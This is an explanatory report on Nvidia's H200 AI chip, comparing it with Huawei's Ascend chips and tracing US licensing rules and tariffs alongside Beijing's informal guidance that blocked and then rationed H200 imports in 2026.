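# Beijing's resistance to Nvidia H200 purchases and Huawei's 2026 chip demand

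## The chips, the companies and the two permissions an H200 needs

The H200 is an artificial intelligence (AI) chip from the American company Nvidia. In January 2026 the US government began allowing licensed sales of the H200 to approved customers in China. Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, but Chinese authorities blocked the purchases and later rationed them. In May, the press reported that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026 from orders it had already received. Nvidia halted its H200 shipments in November. Whether China's restrictions caused Huawei's orders depends on what each chip can do, who wanted to buy it and who could stop the sale.

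### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the weights step by step to build the model. Inference is running the finished model for users. Both consist mostly of multiplication and addition, and an AI chip does many thousands of these operations in parallel. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the biggest models now use tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips. It added that research also takes a large share of computing power, including most of OpenAI's in 2024.

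Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides a chip into logic and memory. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers build by stacking memory dies and placing them beside the logic, stores the data and feeds it across. Buyers therefore compare four figures:

- Computing speed, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOPS). It depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the speed, usually at the cost of more calculation errors, and the newest chips go down to 4.
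- Memory size, in gigabytes (GB).
- Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between memory and logic each second, in terabytes (TB).
- Link bandwidth, the same measure for traffic between one chip and its neighbours.

Computing speed usually limits training, and memory bandwidth usually limits inference, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. A language model answers in two stages. In the "prefill" stage, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each weight it fetches. In the "decode" stage, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and must read the weights again for every token, so memory bandwidth limits how fast it can answer.

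A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, takes up 70 GB. An H200 reads 4.8 TB per second, so it needs about 15 milliseconds to read all the weights, which it must do for each token. A single user therefore cannot get more than about 70 tokens per second, however fast the logic is. Huawei's Ascend 950PR reads 1.6 TB per second, which lowers the limit to about 23. Operators get around this by answering many users in the same pass, but every open conversation takes up memory. Nvidia's older H100 has 80 GB, which leaves little room after loading such a model. Khan and colleagues attribute the H200's doubled output on Llama 2 70B, a Meta model of this size, to its extra memory.

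### Five chips compared

Nvidia's headline speeds are often based on "sparsity", a technique that skips part of the calculation and doubles the stated speed. The table uses the lower, "dense" speeds. The H200's memory and link figures come from Nvidia's product page, and its speeds come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. For the B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, Nvidia's *DGX B200 datasheet* (2026) and server-board page give combined figures for eight chips, so the table divides them by eight. The H20 figures come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*.

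The Huawei figures come from several sources. A Reuters explainer from December 2025, *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, gives the Ascend 910C's bandwidth and its "total processing performance", a measure from US export rules that multiplies speed by the number of bits. The 910C's score of 12,032 works out at 752 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers. Its memory size is from Epoch AI. Its link speed is calculated from a 2025 speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, in which Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, put the links of the 950 series at 2 TB per second, 2.5 times the speed of the 910C's. The 950PR figures are for the faster of its two versions and come from Glenn K. Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, a page of technical notes that draws on Huawei's white paper.

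| Chip | 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | 8-bit speed (TFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 (Hopper, reduced for China) | 148 | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 (Hopper) | 989 | 1,979 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 4,500 | 180 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 752 | no 8-bit floating point | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | about 0.8 TB/s |
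| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 486 | 919 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s |

The H200 calculates more than six times as fast as the H20, but its memory is only a fifth faster. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within US limits that mainly restricted computing power. As a result, the H20 is weak for training models but still competes on price for some inference work.

The H200 has about a third more computing speed and 50 percent more bandwidth than the 910C. In practice, the gap is probably wider. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as the H100, which has the same computing speed as the H200.

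The 950PR is newer than the 910C but slower at 16-bit arithmetic, with half the memory bandwidth. Xu presented it as a specialised chip for prefill and recommendation systems, which need a lot of arithmetic but less bandwidth, so Huawei could use cheaper memory of its own. Epoch AI also cites a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei reserved for the 950DT, a sister chip for decoding and training planned for the fourth quarter of 2026. The 950PR's improvements over the 910C include faster links and support for 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, which the older chip lacks.

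Customers do not always get the top version either. The Atlas 350 card, on sale since March 2026, uses the lesser 950PR, with 804 TFLOPS at 8 bits and 112 GB of memory at 1.4 TB per second. Huawei advertised 2.87 times the H20's speed at 4 bits. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*, that claim is impossible to verify because the H20 has no native 4-bit mode. At 8 bits the ratio is about 2.7, so the claim is roughly fair for computing speed, but the H20's memory is almost three times as fast as the card's.

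Huawei can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910C chips into one machine. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* put the system's dense 16-bit speed at 300,000 TFLOPS, almost double that of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system, although each Ascend chip is only about a third as fast as a Blackwell chip. Huawei's system uses five times as many chips, which is a serious drawback because the company cannot make enough of them.

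### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

Specifications describe what a chip could do with ideal software. Developers wrote most existing AI code on top of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. They also built up tested routines, tools and habits that work only on Nvidia chips. Huawei's counterpart is CANN, which translates programs from common AI frameworks into instructions for Ascend chips.

Accounts differ on how hard it is to move to Huawei's Ascend chips. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of them Huawei engineers, call the move "almost friction-free" in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. They ran the DeepSeek-R1 model on Ascend chips with more output per unit of computing speed than published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800. To do so, they wrote new low-level routines and a new serving system, which few customers could do without Huawei's help.

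Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes the same move from the customer's side. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, moved two inference jobs to a machine with 16 Ascend 910 processors. One used a 300 GB DeepSeek model to grade the answers of twenty other models; the other ran a 540 GB model that handles images and text. The jobs needed twelve patches to Huawei's plug-in for vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. One of the defects corrupted the output without raising an error. Yu also switched off several features that raise throughput, because they broke the calculation. Under sustained load, the processors occasionally crashed and needed a restart. The 540 GB model eventually matched or beat its reference scores.

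Yu's account covers one machine, older than the 950 series, and Yu did not time the same work on Nvidia hardware, but the account fits what others report. Epoch AI considers CANN far less mature than CUDA. Xu acknowledged in 2025 that customers had raised many issues with Ascend, promising to make most of CANN open source by the end of that year. Khan and colleagues describe Huawei's software as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, especially in large clusters, which they say is why developers train Chinese models overwhelmingly on American chips. In training, thousands of chips work on one task for weeks, so a fault in a few of them can hold up all the rest. Faults are less disruptive in inference because an operator can restart one server while the others keep running, so buyers have been more willing to try Ascend for inference.

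### The buyers and the Chinese agencies

ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and runs the Doubao chatbot. Alibaba combines online shopping with a large cloud business and develops the Qwen models. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and is a major games publisher. All three serve hundreds of millions of people, so they need chips for inference on a vast scale as well as for training. In January 2026, Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order more than 200,000 H200s, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *China expected to approve Nvidia H200 imports this quarter after initial hesitation* (2026). Reuters's sources put the price at about $27,000 per chip, so 200,000 would cost about $5.4 billion.

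DeepSeek is a much smaller company that became famous in January 2025 with its R1 model. It served R1 on clusters of Nvidia H800s, while Huawei's cloud division worked to support DeepSeek's growing traffic on Ascend chips. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint.

China's General Administration of Customs controls what crosses the border. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs policy for the electronics industry, and the National Development and Reform Commission handles state economic planning. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and data security, so it has a say when officials present a foreign chip as a security risk. Their responsibilities overlap, and outsiders can rarely tell which agency made a given decision.

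These agencies often work through informal guidance, which officials give companies in meetings or calls without publishing a rule. Reuters reported such guidance on the H200 in January 2026, citing anonymous sources. Customs, the ministry and the planning commission did not respond to its questions. Much of what is known about the Chinese side likewise comes from anonymous sources, without official confirmation.

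### American controls and the H20 episode

American restrictions began in October 2022 with a ban on exports to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product. McGuire describes the aim as keeping China from assembling the enormous numbers of chips needed to develop and run AI models at scale. Nvidia responded with cut-down chips for the Chinese market, first the A800, a version of the A100, and then the H800. After the US government tightened its limits in October 2023, Nvidia developed the H20.

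The H20 sold well for a time, but on 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chip to China. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in its securities filing that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future" and that the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other Nvidia chip with the H20's memory or link bandwidth, the measures on which the H20 was still strong. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the US restrictions also reached the MI308 of AMD, Nvidia's American rival. In its results for the quarter, Nvidia (2025) booked a charge of $4.5 billion for surplus stock and purchase commitments, somewhat less than the $5.5 billion in that headline. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s before the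 requirement and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth.

That summer the Trump administration reversed itself and agreed to license the H20, but Chinese officials began to object. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its products contained any "backdoor". Reuters reported that Beijing blocked the sales in practice from around August. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero. According to Khan and colleagues, regulators banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another cut-down Nvidia product.

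Observers disagreed about Beijing's motive. Khan and colleagues saw an effort, at least ostensibly, to create demand for domestic chips. McGuire thought it was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better American chips, because Chinese companies were so short of computing power that even the H20 would have helped them. In any case, China gave up relatively little by refusing the H20, since Reuters reported that Chinese chips could already match it. No Chinese chip matched the H200, and Khan and colleagues expected Chinese companies to buy it in volume. If Beijing had only been holding out for a better chip, the American offer of December 2025 should have ended its resistance. The customs order of January 2026 against the H200 is evidence against that simple version of McGuire's theory, though Beijing may have wanted larger concessions.

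### An export licence and an import approval

Selling an H200 legally to a company in mainland China requires two permissions. The seller needs an export licence from the US Commerce Department to supply the controlled chip to a named foreign customer. Since January 2026 the department has reviewed applications case by case for chips no more powerful than the H200, as the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) explains. The buyer needs permission from Chinese authorities to import the chip.

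The American permission has a published rule with written conditions, so a company can see what it must satisfy. Import approval in China rests largely on informal guidance. Officials can grant it to some companies, limit it to certain uses or quantities, and change their decisions without notice. In January, even Reuters' sources could not tell whether the restriction was a formal ban or a temporary measure.

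The two permissions also cover different territory. The H20 licence requirement of 2025 treated Hong Kong and Macau as part of China, but goods that arrive in Hong Kong still have to pass mainland customs. A chip can therefore reach Hong Kong lawfully under American export rules and go no further. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes this happening.

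An H200 sale needs permission from both the American and Chinese governments, so either can prevent it. The H20 ran into obstacles from both in 2025, from the American government in April and from the Chinese government starting in August.

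## Washington's approval of H200 sales to selected Chinese customers

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia sell the H200 and AMD sell its comparable MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government. According to a law firm analysis on JD Supra, the Commerce Department implemented the announcement in January 2026 with a new rule on export licences. Trump signed a tariff the same week to collect the fee.

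### The January rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which grants export licences, used to presume that it would refuse any application to ship chips such as the H200 to China. An applicant had to show why its sale deserved an exception. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), announced on 13 January and in force two days later, replaces that presumption with case-by-case review. Officials from the bureau and other agencies weigh each application and can still refuse it.

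To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (the score used in US export rules) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 scores about 15,800 and has a bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, at 36,000 and 8,000 GB per second. A qualifying chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so Nvidia cannot use this route for a new China-only chip like the H20.

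The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The bureau still applies a presumption of denial to chips shipped to China from any other country, and to chips going to a Chinese company's sites outside China and Macau. ByteDance can therefore apply for H200s on better terms for a data centre in China than for one in Malaysia.

To qualify for the new review, the exporter must supply nine certifications, several of which protect American customers. The exporter must show with data that its sales to China will not delay any existing or new order from a US customer for any of its advanced chips. It must also show that the sales will not divert factory capacity from similar or more advanced chips for US users. This is strict as written, because an H200 for China and another chip for an American customer may compete for the same production lines.

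The rule caps exports of each chip model to China and Macau at 50 percent of the total processing performance of that model that the exporter has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The total covers shipments from the first commercial sale shipped to the date of the application. For a single model, this is the same as counting chips, so if Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could send 500,000 to China. All Chinese buyers share the cap, and the rule sets no quota for individual companies.

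An independent laboratory must test every shipment before export. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. It picks a sample from each batch and confirms that the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory size and link bandwidth don't exceed what the application states. The bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason. Exporters who use that laboratory then lose case-by-case review until they find another.

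The remaining conditions concern the customer. The chips may not go to military or military-intelligence users, or to work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. The rule extends these bans to remote access, since users can rent chips over the internet. The customer must explain how it verifies its clients' identities and secures the building that houses the chips. The exporter must give the bureau a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. A cloud company that rents out the chips needs the bureau's approval to give the weights of a model trained on them to an end user not disclosed in the application.

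These last conditions are the hardest to enforce. The exporter signs the certifications, but much of the information comes from the Chinese buyer. The bureau promises to check the relevant parts routinely, by "any methods it deems appropriate", but the rule does not set out a programme of inspections inside Chinese data centres. The laboratory test measures only what a chip can do, so it cannot be used to verify who uses it.

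### The 25 percent tariff

Trump had promised a fee on sales to China, but the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. This may be why the government collects the money when the chips enter the United States. On 14 January Trump signed *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), a proclamation that imposed a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips from the following day. Its legal basis is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

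The duty applies to very few products. According to *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, an alert from the law firm White & Case, it covers chips with a performance score between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB per second, which describes the H200. A second, narrower band covers the MI325X. Boards and servers that contain such chips are also covered. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, consumer products, industry and the public sector, which leaves few taxed uses other than re-export.

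The proclamation rules out drawback, the refund of duty that importers can often claim on goods they later re-export. White & Case infer that the tariff exists to carry out Trump's promise, since the chips must enter the United States for laboratory testing, which triggers the duty. The official justification doesn't fit that purpose well. The proclamation describes the country's dependence on foreign chips as a security risk, noting that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs, yet the duty applies to chips that are only passing through.

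### An order of 10,000 chips

Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders 10,000 H200s for a data centre in China. Nvidia applies to the bureau for a licence. The application lists the customer, its expected remote users and Nvidia's American sales figures. If the bureau and the other reviewing agencies approve it, Nvidia can fill the order with chips that the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company made in Taiwan.

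The factory is a short flight from the Chinese coast, but the chips must cross the Pacific first, because a direct shipment would fall under the old presumption of denial. At the price of about $27,000 that Reuters's sources gave, the order is worth $270 million. If US customs values the chips at that price, the duty is:

10,000 × $27,000 × 0.25 = $67.5 million

The duty is $6,750 per chip. Nvidia could absorb it and keep $202.5 million, or pass it on in full and charge the buyer $337.5 million. If the quoted price already includes the duty, each chip costs $21,600 before duty and the government receives $54 million.

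Next, the laboratory takes its sample and certifies the specifications, and Nvidia files the certificate with the bureau. The chips may leave for China only after that, and the customer still needs import approval. If Chinese customs turns the shipment away, the loss includes up to $67.5 million in American duty, which has already been paid and cannot be reclaimed. Both companies therefore have a reason to wait for a clear signal from Beijing before moving any chips.

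### Who received licences

Press reports in May 2026 put the number of approved Chinese buyers at about ten. In July, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) gave the same figure and named Tencent and ByteDance among the buyers. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described each company's allowance as "understood to be" up to 100,000 chips, but did not present this limit as officially confirmed.

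Better evidence came on 19 November, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records from the Commerce Department. They cover December 2025 to May 2026 and show approvals for 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. The committee highlighted four buyers:

| Company | Main business | Chips approved |
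|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Messaging, games, cloud | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | Online shopping, cloud | 75,000 |
| Baidu | Internet search, AI | 43,000 |
| BYD | Electric cars | 4,000 |

These four account for 272,000 chips, less than a third of the total. Alibaba's 75,000 is far below the 200,000 or more it was reportedly ready to order in January. Tencent's 150,000 exceeds the reported ceiling of 100,000. The ceiling may apply only to H200s, with AMD chips making up the difference, or to each licence rather than each company. The figure may also have been wrong.

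The total includes AMD's chips and may include weaker Nvidia models, so it is not a count of H200s alone. If all 879,000 had been H200s, the 50 percent cap would have required Nvidia to ship about 1.76 million H200s to American customers before exporting the last of the 879,000.

The total does not measure deliveries either, since its entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) pointed out. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told the same House committee that companies had made "very few shipments" under licences for H200s and their equivalents. He called the quantity "trivial", Quaggin reported. Washington had by then approved hundreds of thousands of chips, so American licensing cannot explain why so few had arrived.

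The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 licence approvals.

### The administration's reasons and its critics

Trump said the sales would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The benefit to taxpayers depends on deliveries, because the government collects the duty only on chips that enter the country. The duty would have brought in about $5.9 billion if all 879,000 approved chips had been H200s at $27,000 each and had been delivered.

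Kessler's case was partly strategic, arguing in the Bureau of Industry and Security's release on the January rule that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". That ecosystem presumably includes CUDA, since Chinese developers who stay with Nvidia have less reason to write software for Huawei's chips. The rule's stated aim for the conditions is to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, not to hold them at their current level.

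Critics object that the chips could help the Chinese military. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) noted that all four of the buyers the House committee highlighted are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. The January rule bans sales to "military end users", but the Commerce Department's definition of that term does not automatically cover companies on the Pentagon's list, so a listed company can still get a license to buy AI chips. A listing does not prove that a company would use H200s for military work, but it makes it harder to trust the company's own account of its clients, on which the January rule mostly relies.

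A second concern is the number of chips, which American controls have tried to limit since 2022. The 50 percent cap limits it only loosely, because the cap rises as Nvidia sells more H200s in the United States.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that cannot buy an American chip may be able to rent one in a data centre abroad. The bureau dealt first with purchases by foreign subsidiaries. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stated that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters in China, wherever the chips are going. Some exporters had reason to be unsure. A year earlier the bureau had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration, and it was unclear which older requirements survived. Beijing criticised the guidance,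 though lawyers regarded it as more of a clarification than a new restriction, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

The guidance largely did not restrict renting computing power. On 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted it through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

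Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert, puts the threshold at a combined total processing performance of 12 million. That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, a small data centre by current standards. Data centres that share resources over a network count as one, so operators cannot stay below the threshold by splitting work between them. Operators already above it when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

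The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose social media posts. ByteDance could presumably keep renting foreign chips to select videos for TikTok, but the operators that rent it computing power for its Doubao chatbot would need a licence above the threshold.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Other provisions make it harder for chip designers in China to have foreign factories produce advanced processors.

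The rule followed a dispute inside the administration over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to the company. According to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which the bureau has to administer.

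Neither the rule's summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of its main provisions includes any change to the January policy on direct sales. The two policies are in tension, though they don't formally contradict each other, since both require a licence and neither imposes an outright ban. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that computing power on this scale could help China develop weapons and carry out cyber-espionage. Yet the hypothetical order of 10,000 H200s has a combined score of about 158 million, 13 times the November threshold, and the department had approved far larger orders for data centres inside China. The bureau's security argument applies at least as strongly to chips that Chinese companies own and keep in China, where American officials are less able to see how they are used.

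### Congress

Congress has concentrated on loopholes and oversight. The House passed a bill, introduced in 2025 by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. Lawler argued that China could "access our tech through the cloud". John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that the "most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale". His wording does not rule out sales of the H200, which is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips.

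Some senators wanted to go further. One proposal that Newsday described in mid-November would let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, giving it a direct say over H200 sales. Other proposals would have the Commerce Department track chips after export, or press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on supplies to Chinese chipmakers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that House Democrats were seeking records on the Megaspeed investigation.

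On 17 November, before Congress had acted, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China despite the American approval, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026).

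## Beijing's stop in January 2026 and the months without imports

On 10 December 2025, two days after Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, Chinese officials called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many they wanted. The National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the meetings and promised guidance after reviewing the answers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China holds 'emergency meetings' to discuss Nvidia H200 purchases*, which drew on reporting by The Information. The guidance followed in January. By mid-May no Chinese company had bought an H200, according to the Brookings commentary *Ball game's over*.

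### Orders for two million chips

At the end of December 2025, two people told Reuters that Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. Most of the orders came from large internet companies. Nvidia had only 700,000 chips in stock, about 100,000 of them GH200s, which combine a Hopper chip with a general-purpose Nvidia processor (BNN Bloomberg, *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order*, 2025). At about $27,000 each, two million chips would cost $54 billion.

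The buyers had good reason to want the H200. Reuters' sources expected a module of eight H200s to cost about 1.5 million yuan, a quarter more than a module of H20s had cost, for roughly six times the performance. The same module sold for more than 1.75 million yuan on the grey market.

The two million figure is better evidence of demand than of firm contracts. When Reuters published it, Washington had not yet written its rule and Beijing had not approved any imports. The Financial Times later gave a lower number. Its sources said Nvidia had expected more than one million orders from China, according to *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026), a summary by the news agency Report. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if China allowed the sales. That would buy about 530,000 H200s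 at the module price, well above the 200,000 or more that Bloomberg said ByteDance was ready to order. The American cap would also have been an obstacle, since Nvidia could send two million H200s to China only after shipping four million to customers in the United States.

Accounts also differ on how binding the orders were. Two people told Reuters in early January that Nvidia wanted full payment in advance, with no cancellations or refunds. Nvidia denied taking payment for undelivered orders, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). Some customers placed purchase orders but later told Nvidia that they could not follow through, Tom's Hardware reported in May in *Trump says China is blocking H200 purchases*.

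### The instructions of January

On 7 January The Information reported that Beijing had asked some technology companies to halt their H200 orders that week. The aim was to stop them from stockpiling American chips before the government decided whether to admit the H200 and on what terms, according to RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*. One of Reuters' sources said Beijing had paused the orders because regulators were still working out how many domestic chips each customer would have to buy alongside its H200s, according to The Standard's *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China, sources say*.

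The stop looked temporary on 8 January, when Bloomberg reported that China expected to approve some imports for commercial use within the quarter.

Beijing hardened its position the following week. On Tuesday 13 January, the day the US Commerce Department announced its rule, Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the H200 unless necessary. Reuters reported the meetings the next day, in a story carried by GDN Online. One of its sources said the officials' wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". Kachwala, writing for Reuters, reported that The Information's sources described the directive as "deliberately vague" and said officials planned to deliver it to more companies at further meetings.

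In the same week, customs authorities told customs agents that the H200 was not permitted to enter China, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. MLex's *China tightens tech supply chains with Nvidia H200 curbs, software ban* (2026) added that server makers and technology companies had received a customs notice telling them to halt imports. The word "notice" suggests a written document, although the press knew of it only through unnamed sources. The customs order mattered more than the meetings because a company that judged its purchase "necessary" still could not have imported the chips.

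Officials said they would approve H200 purchases in special circumstances such as university research, according to The Information, but a Reuters source said officials were still discussing exemptions for universities and for research and development. Reuters could not establish whether the instructions covered existing orders or only new ones. Within days, some makers of H200 parts had paused production.

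### Orders, preferences and proposals

Press accounts often mixed these measures with ideas that officials were only considering. By late January the government had softened its position. Companies could buy the H200 but should consider local chips first, according to Asia Times. The table lists each measure by how firmly the sources described it.

| Measure | Reported as | Last reported position |
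|---|---|---|
| Pause H200 orders | Temporary request to some companies, early January | Stricter instruction within a week |
| Buy only when "necessary" | Order to companies, 13 January | "Necessary" left undefined |
| No H200s through customs | Order to customs agents, mid-January | Unclear whether formal or temporary |
| Allow purchases for university research | Exception, mid-January | Still under discussion, by one account |
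| Consider domestic chips first | Preference, late January | In place alongside the conditional approvals |
| Buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200 order | Proposal, from December | Still a proposal in late January |
| Bar H200s from finance and energy | Proposal, December | No decision reported by late January |
| Bar H200s from the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies | Expected condition, January | Not officially confirmed |

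The Information expected Beijing to make buyers of H200s purchase domestic chips too, but on 28 January Reuters still described the proposal only as something officials had discussed. Unlike a ban, which benefits domestic chipmakers by keeping H200s out, a fixed ratio would have let them gain from each H200 imported, because the buyer would also have had to purchase some of their chips.

### How informal guidance works

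Informal guidance of this kind, often called "window guidance", can come from several agencies. The Cyberspace Administration told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders three months before the planning commission and the industry ministry met about the H200 in December. Several companies had indicated that they would buy tens of thousands of the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Bloomberg's sources asked for anonymity because the decision was not public.

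Officials first asked the largest buyers for H200 forecasts, then drew up a position and called the companies back to tell them. The companies still had to seek approval to buy the chips, and customs could stop any that arrived without it.

Companies learn Beijing's policy from what officials say at meetings, from customs notices, or from the outcome of their own applications. Even Nvidia had to guess, and Jensen Huang said in January that he did not expect a formal declaration from Beijing and would take purchase orders as the sign that customers had permission. The orders proved a poor signal, because some of those customers later had to back out.

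Chinese officials have not explained why they kept the instructions unpublished, but the advantages are fairly clear. A published ban would have been an open rebuff to Washington during a trade truce, and officials would have had to repeal it publicly if they changed their minds. The United States could also have challenged it more easily as a trade barrier.

The January guidance did not define "necessary", which The Decoder suggested left officials room to loosen the policy if Chinese AI models fell too far behind. The vague wording also puts the burden of proof on the buyer. Suppose Alibaba wanted 50,000 H200s to train a new Qwen model. With no published rule for its lawyers to check, Alibaba would have to explain to officials why Ascend chips could not do the job, which would show them where domestic chips fall short. A company that is unsure how officials will react will probably ask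 for fewer chips than it wants.

This flexibility prevents companies from planning. Designing a data centre around a particular chip takes months, so a buyer who does not know whether "necessary" will mean the same thing in the spring has a reason to choose a supplier it can count on.

### The conditional approvals of late January

On 28 January, two weeks after the customs order, Reuters reported that China had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Its four sources said other companies were queuing for later approvals. One of them said regulators had consented during Huang's visit to China that week, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. The approved chips were worth $10.8 billion at the quoted price and made up about a fifth of the two million that companies had reportedly ordered.

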